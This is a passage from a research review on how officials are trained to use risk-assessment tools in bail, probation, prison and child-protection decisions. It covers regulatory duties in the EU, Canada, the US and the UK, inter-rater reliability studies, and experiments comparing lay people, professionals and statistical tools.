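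Some risk tools may fall outside these duties. The preamble to the Omnibus gives risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of systems outside the high-risk group, which would leave their users with only the weak literacy duty. The Act also defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. Lawyers could argue that a fixed table of points, like the one behind the PSA, doesn't infer anything because it only adds up numbers that a committee chose in advance. If that argument succeeded, the Act would require no training for officials who use such a table, even when it influences whether someone goes to jail.

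### Canada's duties by level of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including rules-based systems. It binds federal departments when they make administrative decisions. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system on one of four impact levels.

| Level | Likely effects | What staff must receive | Who makes the final decision |
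|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | Nothing | The system may |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Documentation on the system's design and function | The system may |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Documentation and a training course | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Documentation, recurring courses and a means of verifying completion | A person |

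The scale makes sense because a mistake about a minor fee can be fixed with an afternoon's effort and a refund, while a wrong decision about deportation may be impossible to undo. That justifies spending more on training the people who decide deportations. The directive is also unusually concrete, because a manager can tell whether staff have completed a course.

A department can meet the level IV duty even if officials complete the course without understanding it. An official could take the course every year and still read a score of 4 out of 6 as a 67% risk. The training covers the system's design, function and implementation, so the directive doesn't require officials to have any experience of the field. The department decides how long the course is and how often officials take it.

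The department's own answers to the questionnaire determine the level. The department must publish the results, so outsiders can challenge a level that looks suspiciously low, but nobody outside the department has to agree to it first. The directive also doesn't apply to provincial child protection agencies or criminal courts, where officials make many of the decisions discussed here.

### Agency discretion in the United States

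The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must give the people who operate such systems enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output and act on it. Training should be repeated at intervals the agency chooses and cover the particular product and how staff use it.

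Like the Canadian directive, the memorandum is about knowledge of the tool. It also mentions assessment, which the directive doesn't, but it doesn't specify the form, which could be an exam, a supervisor's observation or a short quiz at the end of a video. The agency enforces most of these requirements on itself. It must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice by giving written reasons.

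The memorandum also applies only to the federal executive branch. It does not cover the county judges and state pretrial officers who handle most American bail cases. It also does not cover the federal courts, although they certify their own probation and pretrial officers on the risk tools those officers complete.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does not require training for officials who use risk scores. When a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect is made without "meaningful human involvement", the agency must tell the person affected, let them give their side, and allow them to contest the decision and have a human intervene. These particular safeguards don't apply if someone was meaningfully involved in the decision.

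Competence therefore matters indirectly, because an agency that relies on an official who cannot assess a score risks a finding that the computer made the decision. Under the Act, anyone judging whether the computer made the decision must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour, as a risk score does. The Act sets no minimum level of knowledge or time per case. Ministers can make regulations on what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

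The data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, says more about training. It says reviewers must weigh a recommendation alongside other information and need the authority and competence to go against it. It advises agencies to teach reviewers how the system works, when and how often it is likely to be wrong, and how their own expertise should complement it. The guidance links domain expertise to tool training more clearly than any other government text discussed here.

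The guidance also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. If a benefits officer accepts all 500 of a system's recommendations, she may have checked every file and found no errors, or she may have approved them without checking. The adherence rate is 100% in both cases, so the agency needs some record of what she considered. The warning partly addresses Green's complaint that rules on human oversight assume that people can provide it, but its effect still depends on someone asking for the record.

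### Training for everyone who handles the score

In 2019, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, civil society groups and research laboratories, published ten requirements for American criminal justice tools. These include the most detailed demands on officials, but the Partnership has no power to enforce them. Under *Requirement 6*, clerks and pretrial staff must learn to code data about people correctly, because inconsistent entry makes the predictions worse. Judges and lawyers must have regular, rigorous training on the tool's limitations, its error rates, what the scores mean and how to challenge them.

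The proposal is broader than the government rules because it includes lawyers, while the rules focus mainly on the agency's own staff. In the New Jersey appeal about juvenile custody, a prosecutor trained on the tool could have pointed out what the scores omitted, even if the judge hadn't noticed. A defence lawyer who knows that a tool counts a missed hearing from ten years ago can explain to the judge why her client didn't attend.

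Teaching officials about error rates involves more than giving them an accuracy figure. As Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* explains, if 1% of people will commit a violent crime, a model that predicts that nobody will is 99% accurate but fails to identify any violent offenders. A judge who had learned only the accuracy figure would think the model excellent.

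The Partnership on AI also suggests basic training on confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is. If 40 people in a tool's test data had the same score as a defendant and 10 of them missed court, the estimated risk would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 38%. If 1,000 of 4,000 such people had missed court, the interval would run from about 24% to 26%. A judge who releases people below a 30% risk could be fairly sure that the larger group is under her limit, but not that the smaller one is, even though the report might give 25% in both cases.

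The proposal doesn't specify how many hours this should take or whether anyone should have to pass a test. It notes that researchers still need to find out which training leads to better use of these tools. Judges and parole boards can also consult voluntary guidance on how developers build risk tools and how to check that an evaluator has used one properly.

| Rule | Hours | Content | Test of understanding | Renewal |
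|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not set | Not set for officials, though Article 14 lists what a system must let them do | None | Not set |
| Canadian directive | Not set | The system's design, function and implementation | None, only proof of completion at level IV | Level IV only, interval not set |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not set | The particular product and its use | "Assessment", undefined | Periodic, interval set by the agency |
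| UK Act and earlier guidance | Not set | In the guidance only: how the system works, its likely errors and the reviewer's role | None | Not set |
| Partnership on AI | Not set | Data entry, limitations, error rates, scores and appeals | None | "Regular", interval not set |

### Why trained officials may still decide differently

A court could comply with all of these rules even if one of its judges used a 30% limit and another used a 40% limit.

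A few provisions come close to setting common decision criteria. The UK guidance advises giving reviewers a list of factors to consider, which would direct them to the same facts, but it doesn't specify how much each factor should count or which action should follow. The Partnership on AI's seventh requirement makes policymakers responsible for ensuring that tools reflect public policy goals, and its tenth makes jurisdictions responsible for auditing tools in use. A court could meet both requirements without giving its judges a common threshold.

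The European and British rules, like the English rule against fettering discretion, leave room for a decision matrix that allows exceptions. Some agencies may still be wary of common criteria, because Article 14 protects the ability to disregard an output in any particular situation, and UK law attaches extra duties to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A manager might mistakenly conclude that the safest course is to let every official decide in her own way.

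Common criteria could also make the competence rules easier to enforce, because an inspector could look for misunderstandings in officers' reasons for departing from the criteria. For example, an officer who writes that a score of 4 out of 6 means a 67% risk needs more training, while one who writes that the defendant had a one-way ticket and his savings in cash probably doesn't.

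## Tests of whether officials score the same person alike

Officials who have completed the same training may still score the same person differently. To measure this, researchers have two or more officials independently rate the same people with the same tool, then compare their scores. The level of agreement is called inter-rater reliability.

Some studies give every rater the same written or filmed case. This is cheap, but it tests only whether raters apply the scoring rules alike, because they all start from the same facts. In a full field study, two officials each interview the same person and search the records, so the results also depend on what each official asked and found. *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* (2018), a test of one correctional tool, points out that far more research has examined how well such tools predict than how reliably people score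 them.

### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of people to whom the raters give the same score. It tends to flatter the raters, since two officers who assigned scores at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When two officers rate the same 100 people as high or low risk, a kappa of 1 means they agreed on every person, and a kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

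| | Second officer: high | Second officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer: high | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First officer: low | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If two officers rate the same 100 people and agree on 80, their percentage agreement is 80%. Each officer rates 30% of people as high risk and the rest as low risk. If they had assigned those ratings at random, both would have said "high" for 9% of people (30% × 30%) and "low" for 49% (70% × 70%), which makes chance agreement 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, meaning that the officers achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

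Now suppose that each officer rates only ten of the 100 people as high risk and they never choose the same person. They still agree on 80%, the people both rate as low risk, but chance agreement is now 82% and kappa falls to about −0.11. In an agency where most people are low risk, percentage agreement can therefore be high even if officers disagree about every person they rate as high risk.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the people rated. If one officer scores three people at 10, 20 and 30 and a harsher colleague scores them at 15, 25 and 35, the variance between people is 100 and the variance between officers is 12.5. The version of the intraclass correlation that counts constant gaps between raters is then 100 ÷ 112.5, or 0.89. An ordinary correlation would be 1 because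 it ignores the five-point gap, even though five points could move someone into a higher risk band.

The intraclass correlation depends heavily on who is in the sample. If the first officer's scores were 19, 20 and 21 and the second's were 24, 25 and 26, they would still differ by five points, but the correlation would fall to 0.07. A study that mixes very safe and very dangerous people will therefore report better reliability than a study of borderline cases, even if the officers are equally careful in both.

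### Where trained staff agree

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) is a 54-item tool used to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending and to plan treatment. It covers ten areas, including criminal history, work, family and attitudes. Staff interview the offender for 35 to 45 minutes and check the answers against police and court files. More than 600 American agencies were using it by 2004, according to the National Institute of Corrections' *Topics in Community Corrections* (2004).

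Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised*, tested 167 correctional staff at the end of a compulsory three-day course. Each scored the same written description of one offender. On average, 91% gave the most common answer to an item, and 86% placed the man in the tool's medium/high risk band. Most of the others put him one band lower.

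The 86% figure overstates how often two officers would agree, because the study's counts imply that two staff members picked at random would have chosen the same band about 75% of the time. All the staff scored the same offender, so the researchers couldn't run the usual reliability tests, and he may have been easy to place in a band.

The answers to individual items are more informative. Staff could mark an item as a risk factor, mark it as not a risk factor, or circle it if they thought the description didn't give enough information.

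| Item | Risk factor | Not a risk factor | Not enough information | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any prior adult conviction | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Ever punished for misconduct in an institution | 15% | 55% | 27% | 3% |
| Relies on social assistance | 7% | 23% | 57% | 13% |
| Criminal family or spouse | 9% | 51% | 37% | 3% |
| Severe interference from emotional problems | 35% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
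| Attitudes support crime | 17% | 82% | 1% | 0% |

Staff were almost unanimous about the man's convictions, which they could read from a record, but divided over how badly emotional problems interfered with his life, which required judgement. They also split three ways on misconduct in an institution, apparently because the description was vague, even though such misconduct is a matter of record. Much of the disagreement was about what to do when a fact is missing. Training can settle that with a rule, such as the PSA manual's instruction that officers leave out a pending charge they can't confirm.

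The high agreement about the man's attitudes may not carry over to real work, because whoever wrote the description had already turned an interview into a few sentences. In a real interview, one officer may take a sullen answer as hostility to the law, while another puts it down to tiredness. Lowenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a true test would have staff gather their own information from the same offender. When Connecticut was choosing its probation tools, it partly checked how officers handled the interview stage. The state trained 60 officers for five days and had them assess about 1,000 offenders. Reviewers then checked every completed form, along with audiotapes of the sessions, and gave each officer written feedback on errors.

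The LSI-R study also can't show that the course produced the agreement, because it had no untrained comparison group. Because the trainees had scored only two cases before the exam, the researchers expected agreement to rise with practice, but they didn't retest them.

### Whether training improves prediction

Careless scoring also limits how well a tool can predict. A standard formula gives the size of the loss when the outcome itself is measured accurately:

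observed correlation = correlation with perfect scoring × √reliability

A correlation of 0 means that scores have no relationship with the outcome, and 1 means a perfect relationship. If perfectly scored forms would correlate at 0.25 with later imprisonment, a reliability of 0.5 would reduce the correlation an agency sees to about 0.18. Training that makes scoring more reliable should therefore make the scores more useful.

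Flores, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting Outcome With the Level of Service Inventory-Revised*, looked for this effect among 2,030 offenders in nine residential facilities in Ohio. They compared offenders' LSI-R scores with whether they were later incarcerated. The National Institute of Corrections published these figures from the 2004 manuscript.

| Facilities | Correlation with later incarceration |
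|---|---|
| Formal staff training | 0.21 |
| No formal training | 0.08 |
| Three or more years' use of the tool | 0.25 |
| Less than three years' use | 0.14 |

Suppose that half of all offenders get a high score and half are later incarcerated. With a correlation of 0.21, about 60% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers would be incarcerated. With a correlation of 0.08, the figures would be 54% and 46%, and the score would be nearly worthless for decisions about individuals.

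This is fairly good evidence that untrained scoring and poor prediction go together, but much weaker evidence that training is the cause, because facilities weren't randomly assigned to training. A facility that pays for formal training may also keep better files or lose fewer staff, and either could improve its scoring. With only nine facilities, one unusual facility can change the results considerably. Training and years of use may also overlap, so the study can't cleanly separate the benefits of training from those of practice.

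Bonta and colleagues found worrying rates of scoring error when agencies introduced the LSI-R, and their results indicated that training beforehand could reduce these errors. Their research, which the National Institute of Corrections also describes, makes the causal explanation more plausible.

### Federal officers with and without a tool

US federal probation officers are a good test of how far domain expertise alone produces agreement. They have at least a bachelor's degree, complete a six-week academy course and usually arrive with experience from another probation service. For *Training to See Risk*, Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues asked more than 1,000 of them in 2010 and 2011 to assess the same man twice, first by judgement alone and then with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), the federal tool for people under supervision after a conviction.

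The officers watched a 24-minute mock interview with a man in his fifties who had firearms charges and a long history of methamphetamine addiction. He now had a job, a stable home and a plan for avoiding relapse. They also read his presentence report and prison release papers. Relying on their own judgement, about 50% rated him a moderate risk, 30% low/moderate, 17% high and 2% low. On the second day, after learning the PCRA's scoring rules and practising on other cases, they watched the same video and scored him with the tool. This time 91% rated him low/moderate and nobody rated him high.

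Two officers picked at random would have agreed about 37% of the time using judgement alone and about 83% of the time using the PCRA. All the officers had been asked to take an eight-hour online course on the principles of risk assessment before the first rating, so expertise and general training had not brought them close to agreement without the tool.

The design may make the tool look somewhat better than it is. By the second rating, the officers had already seen the video and had a day of training, so the study can't distinguish the tool's effect from the training's. In the first round, nobody had told them what "moderate" or "high" meant. Two officers who both thought the man had a 30% chance of reoffending might have rated him differently, one as moderate and the other as low/moderate. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what the words meant, and an agency could reduce it by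 defining its bands, even without a statistical tool.

Two-thirds of the officers placed the man in a higher risk band than his PCRA score indicated. Oleson and colleagues suggest that officers have reason to be cautious, because they face blame if someone they rated low commits a serious crime but few consequences if they supervise a harmless person too closely. Experience could make them more cautious.

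The federal courts train and certify officers to use the PCRA. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018) covers certification as part of introducing the tool, along with continuing monitoring and research. The two-day exercise is encouraging evidence for the training, since most officers got the tool's answer on their first or second attempt. It doesn't show what certification adds, because it didn't compare certified officers with uncertified ones or test whether the skill lasted.

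Certified officers may also find different facts about the same defendant. *Pretrial Supervision* (Bechtel, Connor and Lowenkamp, 2022) describes how a federal pretrial officer checks the defendant's criminal record, offers a voluntary interview and tries to confirm details such as employment through other sources. The officer then completes the Pretrial Risk Assessment, the federal tool for defendants awaiting trial, and makes a recommendation to the court. If one officer reaches the defendant's employer and another doesn't, they may score him differently even though both know the rules. An article in Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services* (2024) identifies high caseloads, too few staff and the short time before the first hearing as common obstacles to accurate pretrial scoring.

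### Statistical and consensus tools in child protection

How developers build a tool also affects how consistently people score it. Child protection agencies have used two kinds. With a consensus tool, the social worker considers a list of factors that experts have agreed on, then judges the family's overall risk. With a statistical tool, the social worker answers questions about facts that researchers found preceded abuse or neglect in past cases, and the answers determine the risk level.

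Baird (1997), in *Child Abuse and Neglect*, compared consensus tools from Washington and California with a statistical tool from Michigan developed from a study of 2,000 families. Workers using the Michigan tool agreed far more often, and reliability for the other two was well below an adequate level. Baird, Wagner and colleagues (2001), in *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services*, add that raters differed to some extent under all the systems they examined, including the statistical one.

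Because Baird compared whole systems, the result doesn't show which feature of the Michigan tool helped. Its questions may have been clearer, or most of the improvement may have come from removing the final judgement about overall risk. The second explanation would matter more for policy, since an agency could then keep its experts' list of factors and change only how workers combine them.

A review by D'Andrade, Austin and Benton (2008), *Risk and safety assessment in child welfare*, found that the statistical tools also predicted better than the consensus tools. This matters because agreement would be a poor reason to choose the statistical tools if they predicted badly. The review had relatively few studies to draw on, and those studies defined and measured outcomes in different ways.

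Tools that leave the overall rating to the official can still produce high agreement after training. The Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY) has officers rate a set of factors and decide for themselves whether a young person's overall risk is low, moderate or high. In *Field Reliability of the SAVRY with Juvenile Probation Officers*, by Vincent, Guy and colleagues, 408 juvenile probation officers and social workers rated four standard cases as part of their training. The probation officers' ratings agreed closely with those of an expert panel on overall risk and total scores.

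Officers trained by a specially prepared colleague did better than those trained by an expert. Colleagues may know which items confuse people in daily work, though the two groups of officers could also have differed in other ways. The result still suggests that an agency can train staff well without an outside specialist for every course. But like the LSI-R test, the exercise used prepared cases, and it took place during training, when officers would remember the rules best.

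### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

The experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) is the clearest evidence that expertise and training don't guarantee agreement. The researchers invited experienced forensic psychiatrists and psychologists to a two-day workshop on the tools that courts use to assess sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases.

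The experts came back weeks later, met a real attorney and scored offenders from their files. All 108 who took part in this stage had the same files, but they didn't know that. The researchers had led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than the defence group did.

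The researchers reported effect sizes of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* says the effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools. Murrie stressed that most experts try to be objective and that not all showed the bias.

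Most officials who use risk tools, such as probation officers, aren't hired by the prosecution or the defence, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a public agency. But they do have employers, and an employer's preference for caution could influence scores even if nobody is told to inflate them. The experiment also compared the two sides only with each other, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

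### When officials agree on the wrong score

If Murrie and colleagues had told all 108 experts that they were working for the prosecution, the experts would probably have agreed with each other more, but their scores would have been no more accurate. Officers in a probation office could likewise agree because they all fear the same scandal. A reliability test that uses only raters from that office would not detect this shared bias, so an agency should include raters from elsewhere.

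Officers who rely on the same record can also agree on an error. Suppose a court postpones a hearing but the clerk records the defendant as absent. Ten officers who consult the record will all count a missed court date, and kappa will be as high as if the entry were correct. An officer who spoke to the defendant might learn about the postponement and correct the score, which would lower the measured agreement.

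The 2018 test of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a correctional tool in the same family as the LSI-R, measured agreement and accuracy separately. Trained raters showed adequate to strong reliability across the tool's sections, but their accuracy varied widely from item to item. An agency that measured only agreement could have missed the items its staff scored incorrectly.

An officer who matches the answer key has shown only that she can apply the tool's rules. In the federal exercise, "correct" meant the band that the PCRA gave to the man in the video. To find out whether people with his score reoffend at the expected rate, an agency has to follow many of them over time.

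An agency could improve agreement by dropping every item that requires an interview or an opinion. Some developers of pretrial tools have moved toward this, partly because officers have so little time, and the PSA already has no such items. But the tool would then miss a new job or an end to drug use, which officers need to know about when they plan supervision. If the interview items add little to the prediction when staff score them under normal working conditions, the agency can drop them from the risk score and still ask about them when it plans treatment.

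## Controlled experiments with lay people, professionals and trained users

Two officers can agree on a score and both predict badly, or read the score correctly and use it poorly. Experiments can separate these problems because everyone reads the same short description of a defendant, while the researchers vary who reads it, whether a risk score appears beside it, or whether readers learn afterwards if they were right.

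### Lay people against a commercial tool

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), an early and much-cited experiment, seemed to show that expertise makes little difference. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each of them 50 descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, listing sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the commercial tool that California's prisons also use.

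*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) found a similar figure for lay people. Its 20 participants each rated 200 defendants from the same county and averaged 62.4%.

This may be due more to the task than to the people. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only two facts about each defendant predicted almost as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. If two facts contain nearly all the useful information in a file, an experienced judge who reads the whole file will predict little better than someone who knows only those two facts.

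People and software could still complement each other if they made different mistakes. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) turned the lay participants' answers into a human risk score and combined it with COMPAS. The two disagreed about some defendants, but the combination didn't predict significantly better. The participants had only the written description, so they couldn't supply facts missing from the file.

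### How much feedback mattered

Dressel and Farid told participants after each prediction whether it was correct. Judges rarely get such feedback. They may never hear what happened to a defendant they released, and they can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, therefore repeated the experiment with 645 lay participants, who made 32,250 predictions. Each participant saw cases from one of four sets, and the researchers randomly chose who would get feedback. The two sets from Broward County show how much the results depend on the outcome people have to predict.

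| Outcome to predict | Share of defendants with that outcome | Correct without feedback | Correct with feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% |

The figures with feedback come from each participant's last ten predictions, after they had had time to learn.

Feedback added only two points for arrests of any kind, but it made a much larger difference when the outcome was rare. People in the replication came close to COMPAS without feedback, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi seem to overstate its role when they call the strong lay performance in the original study a likely artefact of immediate feedback.

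So few defendants had a new arrest for violence that COMPAS was right no more often than someone who predicted "no" every time. The participants' 60% accuracy does show a failure, however, because they predicted far too many such arrests even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how rare these were. Feedback largely corrected this by teaching participants how common violence was, rather than which defendants would be violent.

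Lin and colleagues also tested how well participants ranked defendants by risk, using records from the LSI-R, the interview-based correctional tool discussed earlier. Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw age and sex with a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as work, friends and drinking. Scientific American reports that Goel, one of the researchers, had suspected that the extra detail would distract people. It didn't make their rankings worse, but it hardly improved them, while a statistical model ranked defendants better when it had more information.

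Suppose an agency has 1,000 people on probation, 90 of whom will go back to prison, and it can closely supervise only 500. If it chose the 500 at random, it could expect to include 45 of the 90. At the rates in one of the experiments, the 500 that participants considered riskiest would include about 52, the LSI-R's riskiest 500 would include 67, and the statistical model's would include 72. These participants had the fuller descriptions but no feedback. Lin and colleagues compared rankings only among people who didn't receive feedback, so it is unclear whether feedback would have improved the participants' ranking.

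They suggest that courts could have judges write down their own risk estimates, then tell them how many of the people they rated "high risk" went on to reoffend. This might well correct a general tendency to overestimate danger. But courts can learn whether people reoffend only if they release them, so a judge who jailed everyone she considered dangerous would get no feedback on those judgements.

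### People who see the score

Most officials who use a risk tool see its score before they decide. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, simulated this with 554 lay participants, who first had to pass a comprehension test on a short tutorial. Each participant then estimated how likely each of 25 defendants, if released before trial, would be to miss court or be arrested again. The researchers randomly chose which participants saw the score from a machine-learning tool.

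Participants who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the tool alone. Because Green and Chen paid bonuses for accuracy, participants could have expected to earn more by copying the score every time.

Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (the score − average estimate without it)

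Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 40%, the tool's estimate is 20%, and people who see the score estimate 35%. The influence is then (35 − 40) ÷ (20 − 40), or 0.25, which means the estimate of people who see the score is a quarter of the way from 40% to the tool's 20%.

By this measure, a score higher than people's own estimates had 25.9% more influence on them when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. An influence of 0.40 for white defendants, for example, would mean about 0.50 for Black defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the tool's score when the defendant was Black. The tool didn't use race as an input, but participants saw it in the descriptions, as a judge would see it in court. An agency that tested only its software would have missed this disparity.

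Participants were also poor judges of when to rely on the tool. The more confident they were in their own performance, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. This experiment gives agencies a reason not to tell officials to depart from a score whenever they feel sure of themselves.

Others may barely react to a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

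### When a score changes the decision as well as the prediction

A better prediction doesn't guarantee a better decision, as Green and Chen argued in the 2021 article discussed earlier. In their experiment, 2,140 lay participants considered either bail cases or applications for government home improvement loans. Some saw a risk score and some didn't. Within each group, about a quarter estimated risks and the rest made decisions, such as whether to release or detain a defendant.

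The researchers had one group estimate risk and another make the decisions, because estimating a risk makes people think about risk, which could change what they decide. They used the first group's average estimate for each person as a stand-in for how risky the second group thought that person was. They could then test whether seeing a score changed people's decisions when the perceived risk was the same.

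| Setting and perceived risk | Refused without a score | Refused with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Bail, 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Loan, 30% | 9% | 19% |

"Refused" means detained or turned down for a loan. The bail figures follow from the coefficients that Green and Chen published.

In bail cases, the score made people more sensitive to risk. They became more lenient towards defendants whose risk they judged to be below about 42% and harsher towards those above it. Overall detention fell slightly, but simulations based on these results suggested that the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

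In loan cases, people became more cautious at every level of risk. The score lowered their average estimate of an applicant's risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen's simulations suggested that participants would have rejected about 15% of applicants if they had kept their old attitude to risk, but the actual rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%.

Participants don't seem to have noticed any of this. After making their decisions, those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

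This experiment is some of the best evidence for common decision criteria. Two agencies could give their staff equally good risk scores and find that one group became harsher and the other more selective, though nobody had chosen either policy. With a written threshold, such a change would at least be visible in the number of overrides. However, the experiment doesn't show that a threshold would work, because no participant had one.

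The gains in accuracy were also modest. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared error. A 30% estimate of the chance that a defendant would miss court scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, if the defendant came and 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, if not. In the bail cases, the average score was 0.72 without the tool and 0.75 with it, which is what a participant would have scored by answering 50% for every defendant. The improvement for loans was larger, from 0.75 to 0.83.

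It is less certain whether judges would react the same way. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. In another experiment, when 83 law students had a risk assessment, they gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. Neither experiment recorded how risky participants thought the defendants were. The scores may have changed the judges' estimates of risk, the weight they gave to it, or both.

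### Professionals and crowd workers in Catalonia

Most of these experiments still use lay people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review found that much of the research directly comparing people with risk tools relies on participants from crowdsourcing platforms, and that there are substantial gaps in what is known about how people differ in their responses to a score. An important exception is *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), in which lay people and professionals who work with a real tool did the same task.

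RisCanvi is a risk assessment tool that Catalonia's Justice Department has used in its prisons since 2010. Staff complete 43 items about a prisoner, usually every six months, and a team then uses the items and the tool's output to make a decision. Portela and colleagues built a statistical version of the part that predicts violent reoffending. They recruited 541 crowd workers and 68 other participants, including data scientists, criminology students and professionals from the Justice Department. Everyone practised on three cases and then estimated the risk in 11 more. After making each estimate, most participants saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own.

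The researchers measured how well people ranked the cases. A value of 0.77 means there is a 77% chance that a randomly chosen reoffender got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. These results are for participants who gave and received risks as percentages.

| Group | First estimate | After seeing the tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 |
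| Crowd workers, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Crowd workers never shown the tool's estimate | 0.65 | – |
| Data science professionals | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Justice Department professionals, first group | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Justice Department professionals, second group | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Before they saw the tool's estimate, the Justice Department professionals ranked the cases no better than the crowd workers who never saw it. They look better when compared with the crowd workers who knew that advice was coming. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expect advice may put less effort into their first answer. If the professionals did the same, they should be compared with the crowd workers who expected advice, who scored 0.58 and 0.59, and the first group was somewhat ahead of them. If the professionals made a full effort from the start, their experience gave them no measurable advantage.

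The professionals' larger gain came after they saw the tool's estimate. Prison-field participants changed their answers in 37% of cases, compared with 26% for crowd workers and 13% for data scientists. The tool's own ranking of these cases scored 0.75, so moving towards its estimate would usually help. The professionals may have gained more simply because they were more willing to change their answers in response to it.

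That conflicts with the finding by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), which Green and Chen cite, that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people. One difference is that many of the Catalan professionals already used RisCanvi at work. Some believed the study used the same algorithm, although the introduction stated otherwise. Their readiness to follow the algorithm may have come from years of using RisCanvi rather than from knowing more about crime. Because the professionals had both kinds of experience, the study can't separate the effect of domain expertise from that of practice with the tool.

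The small numbers of cases and professionals also limit the conclusions the results can support. Only three of the 11 cases were reoffenders, so each participant's ranking was judged on 24 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The gap between 0.77 and 0.67 amounts to two or three of those pairs. The first group of Justice Department professionals had 25 people, split between two ways of showing risk, and only six people in the second group used percentages. Some of the differences between the specialists and the crowd workers were statistically significant, but those tests pooled the professionals in the first group with students and data scientists.

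Legal experience doesn't guarantee that someone will use all the information in a case file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton on judges' bail decisions, in which a simple rule using only two factors best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Lin and colleagues' lay participants also failed to benefit from a more detailed description. If an experienced judge uses two facts out of ten, a statistical tool that uses all ten has an advantage.

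Portela and colleagues also held group discussions with 13 participants. The prison specialists considered a reoffending risk above 30% high, while some data scientists didn't consider even 50% high. The accuracy figures don't show this difference, but it could lead them to opposite decisions about a prisoner with a 40% risk, like the two judges with different release limits.

The professionals also said that in their real work they saw some colleagues fill in the tool punitively and others protectively. They admitted to "compensating", or raising one item and lowering another until the total matched what they thought the prisoner deserved. This in effect overrides the tool, but a record of overrides would not show it. Most of the professionals wanted a team to review how colleagues had scored the items.

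### What training taught people

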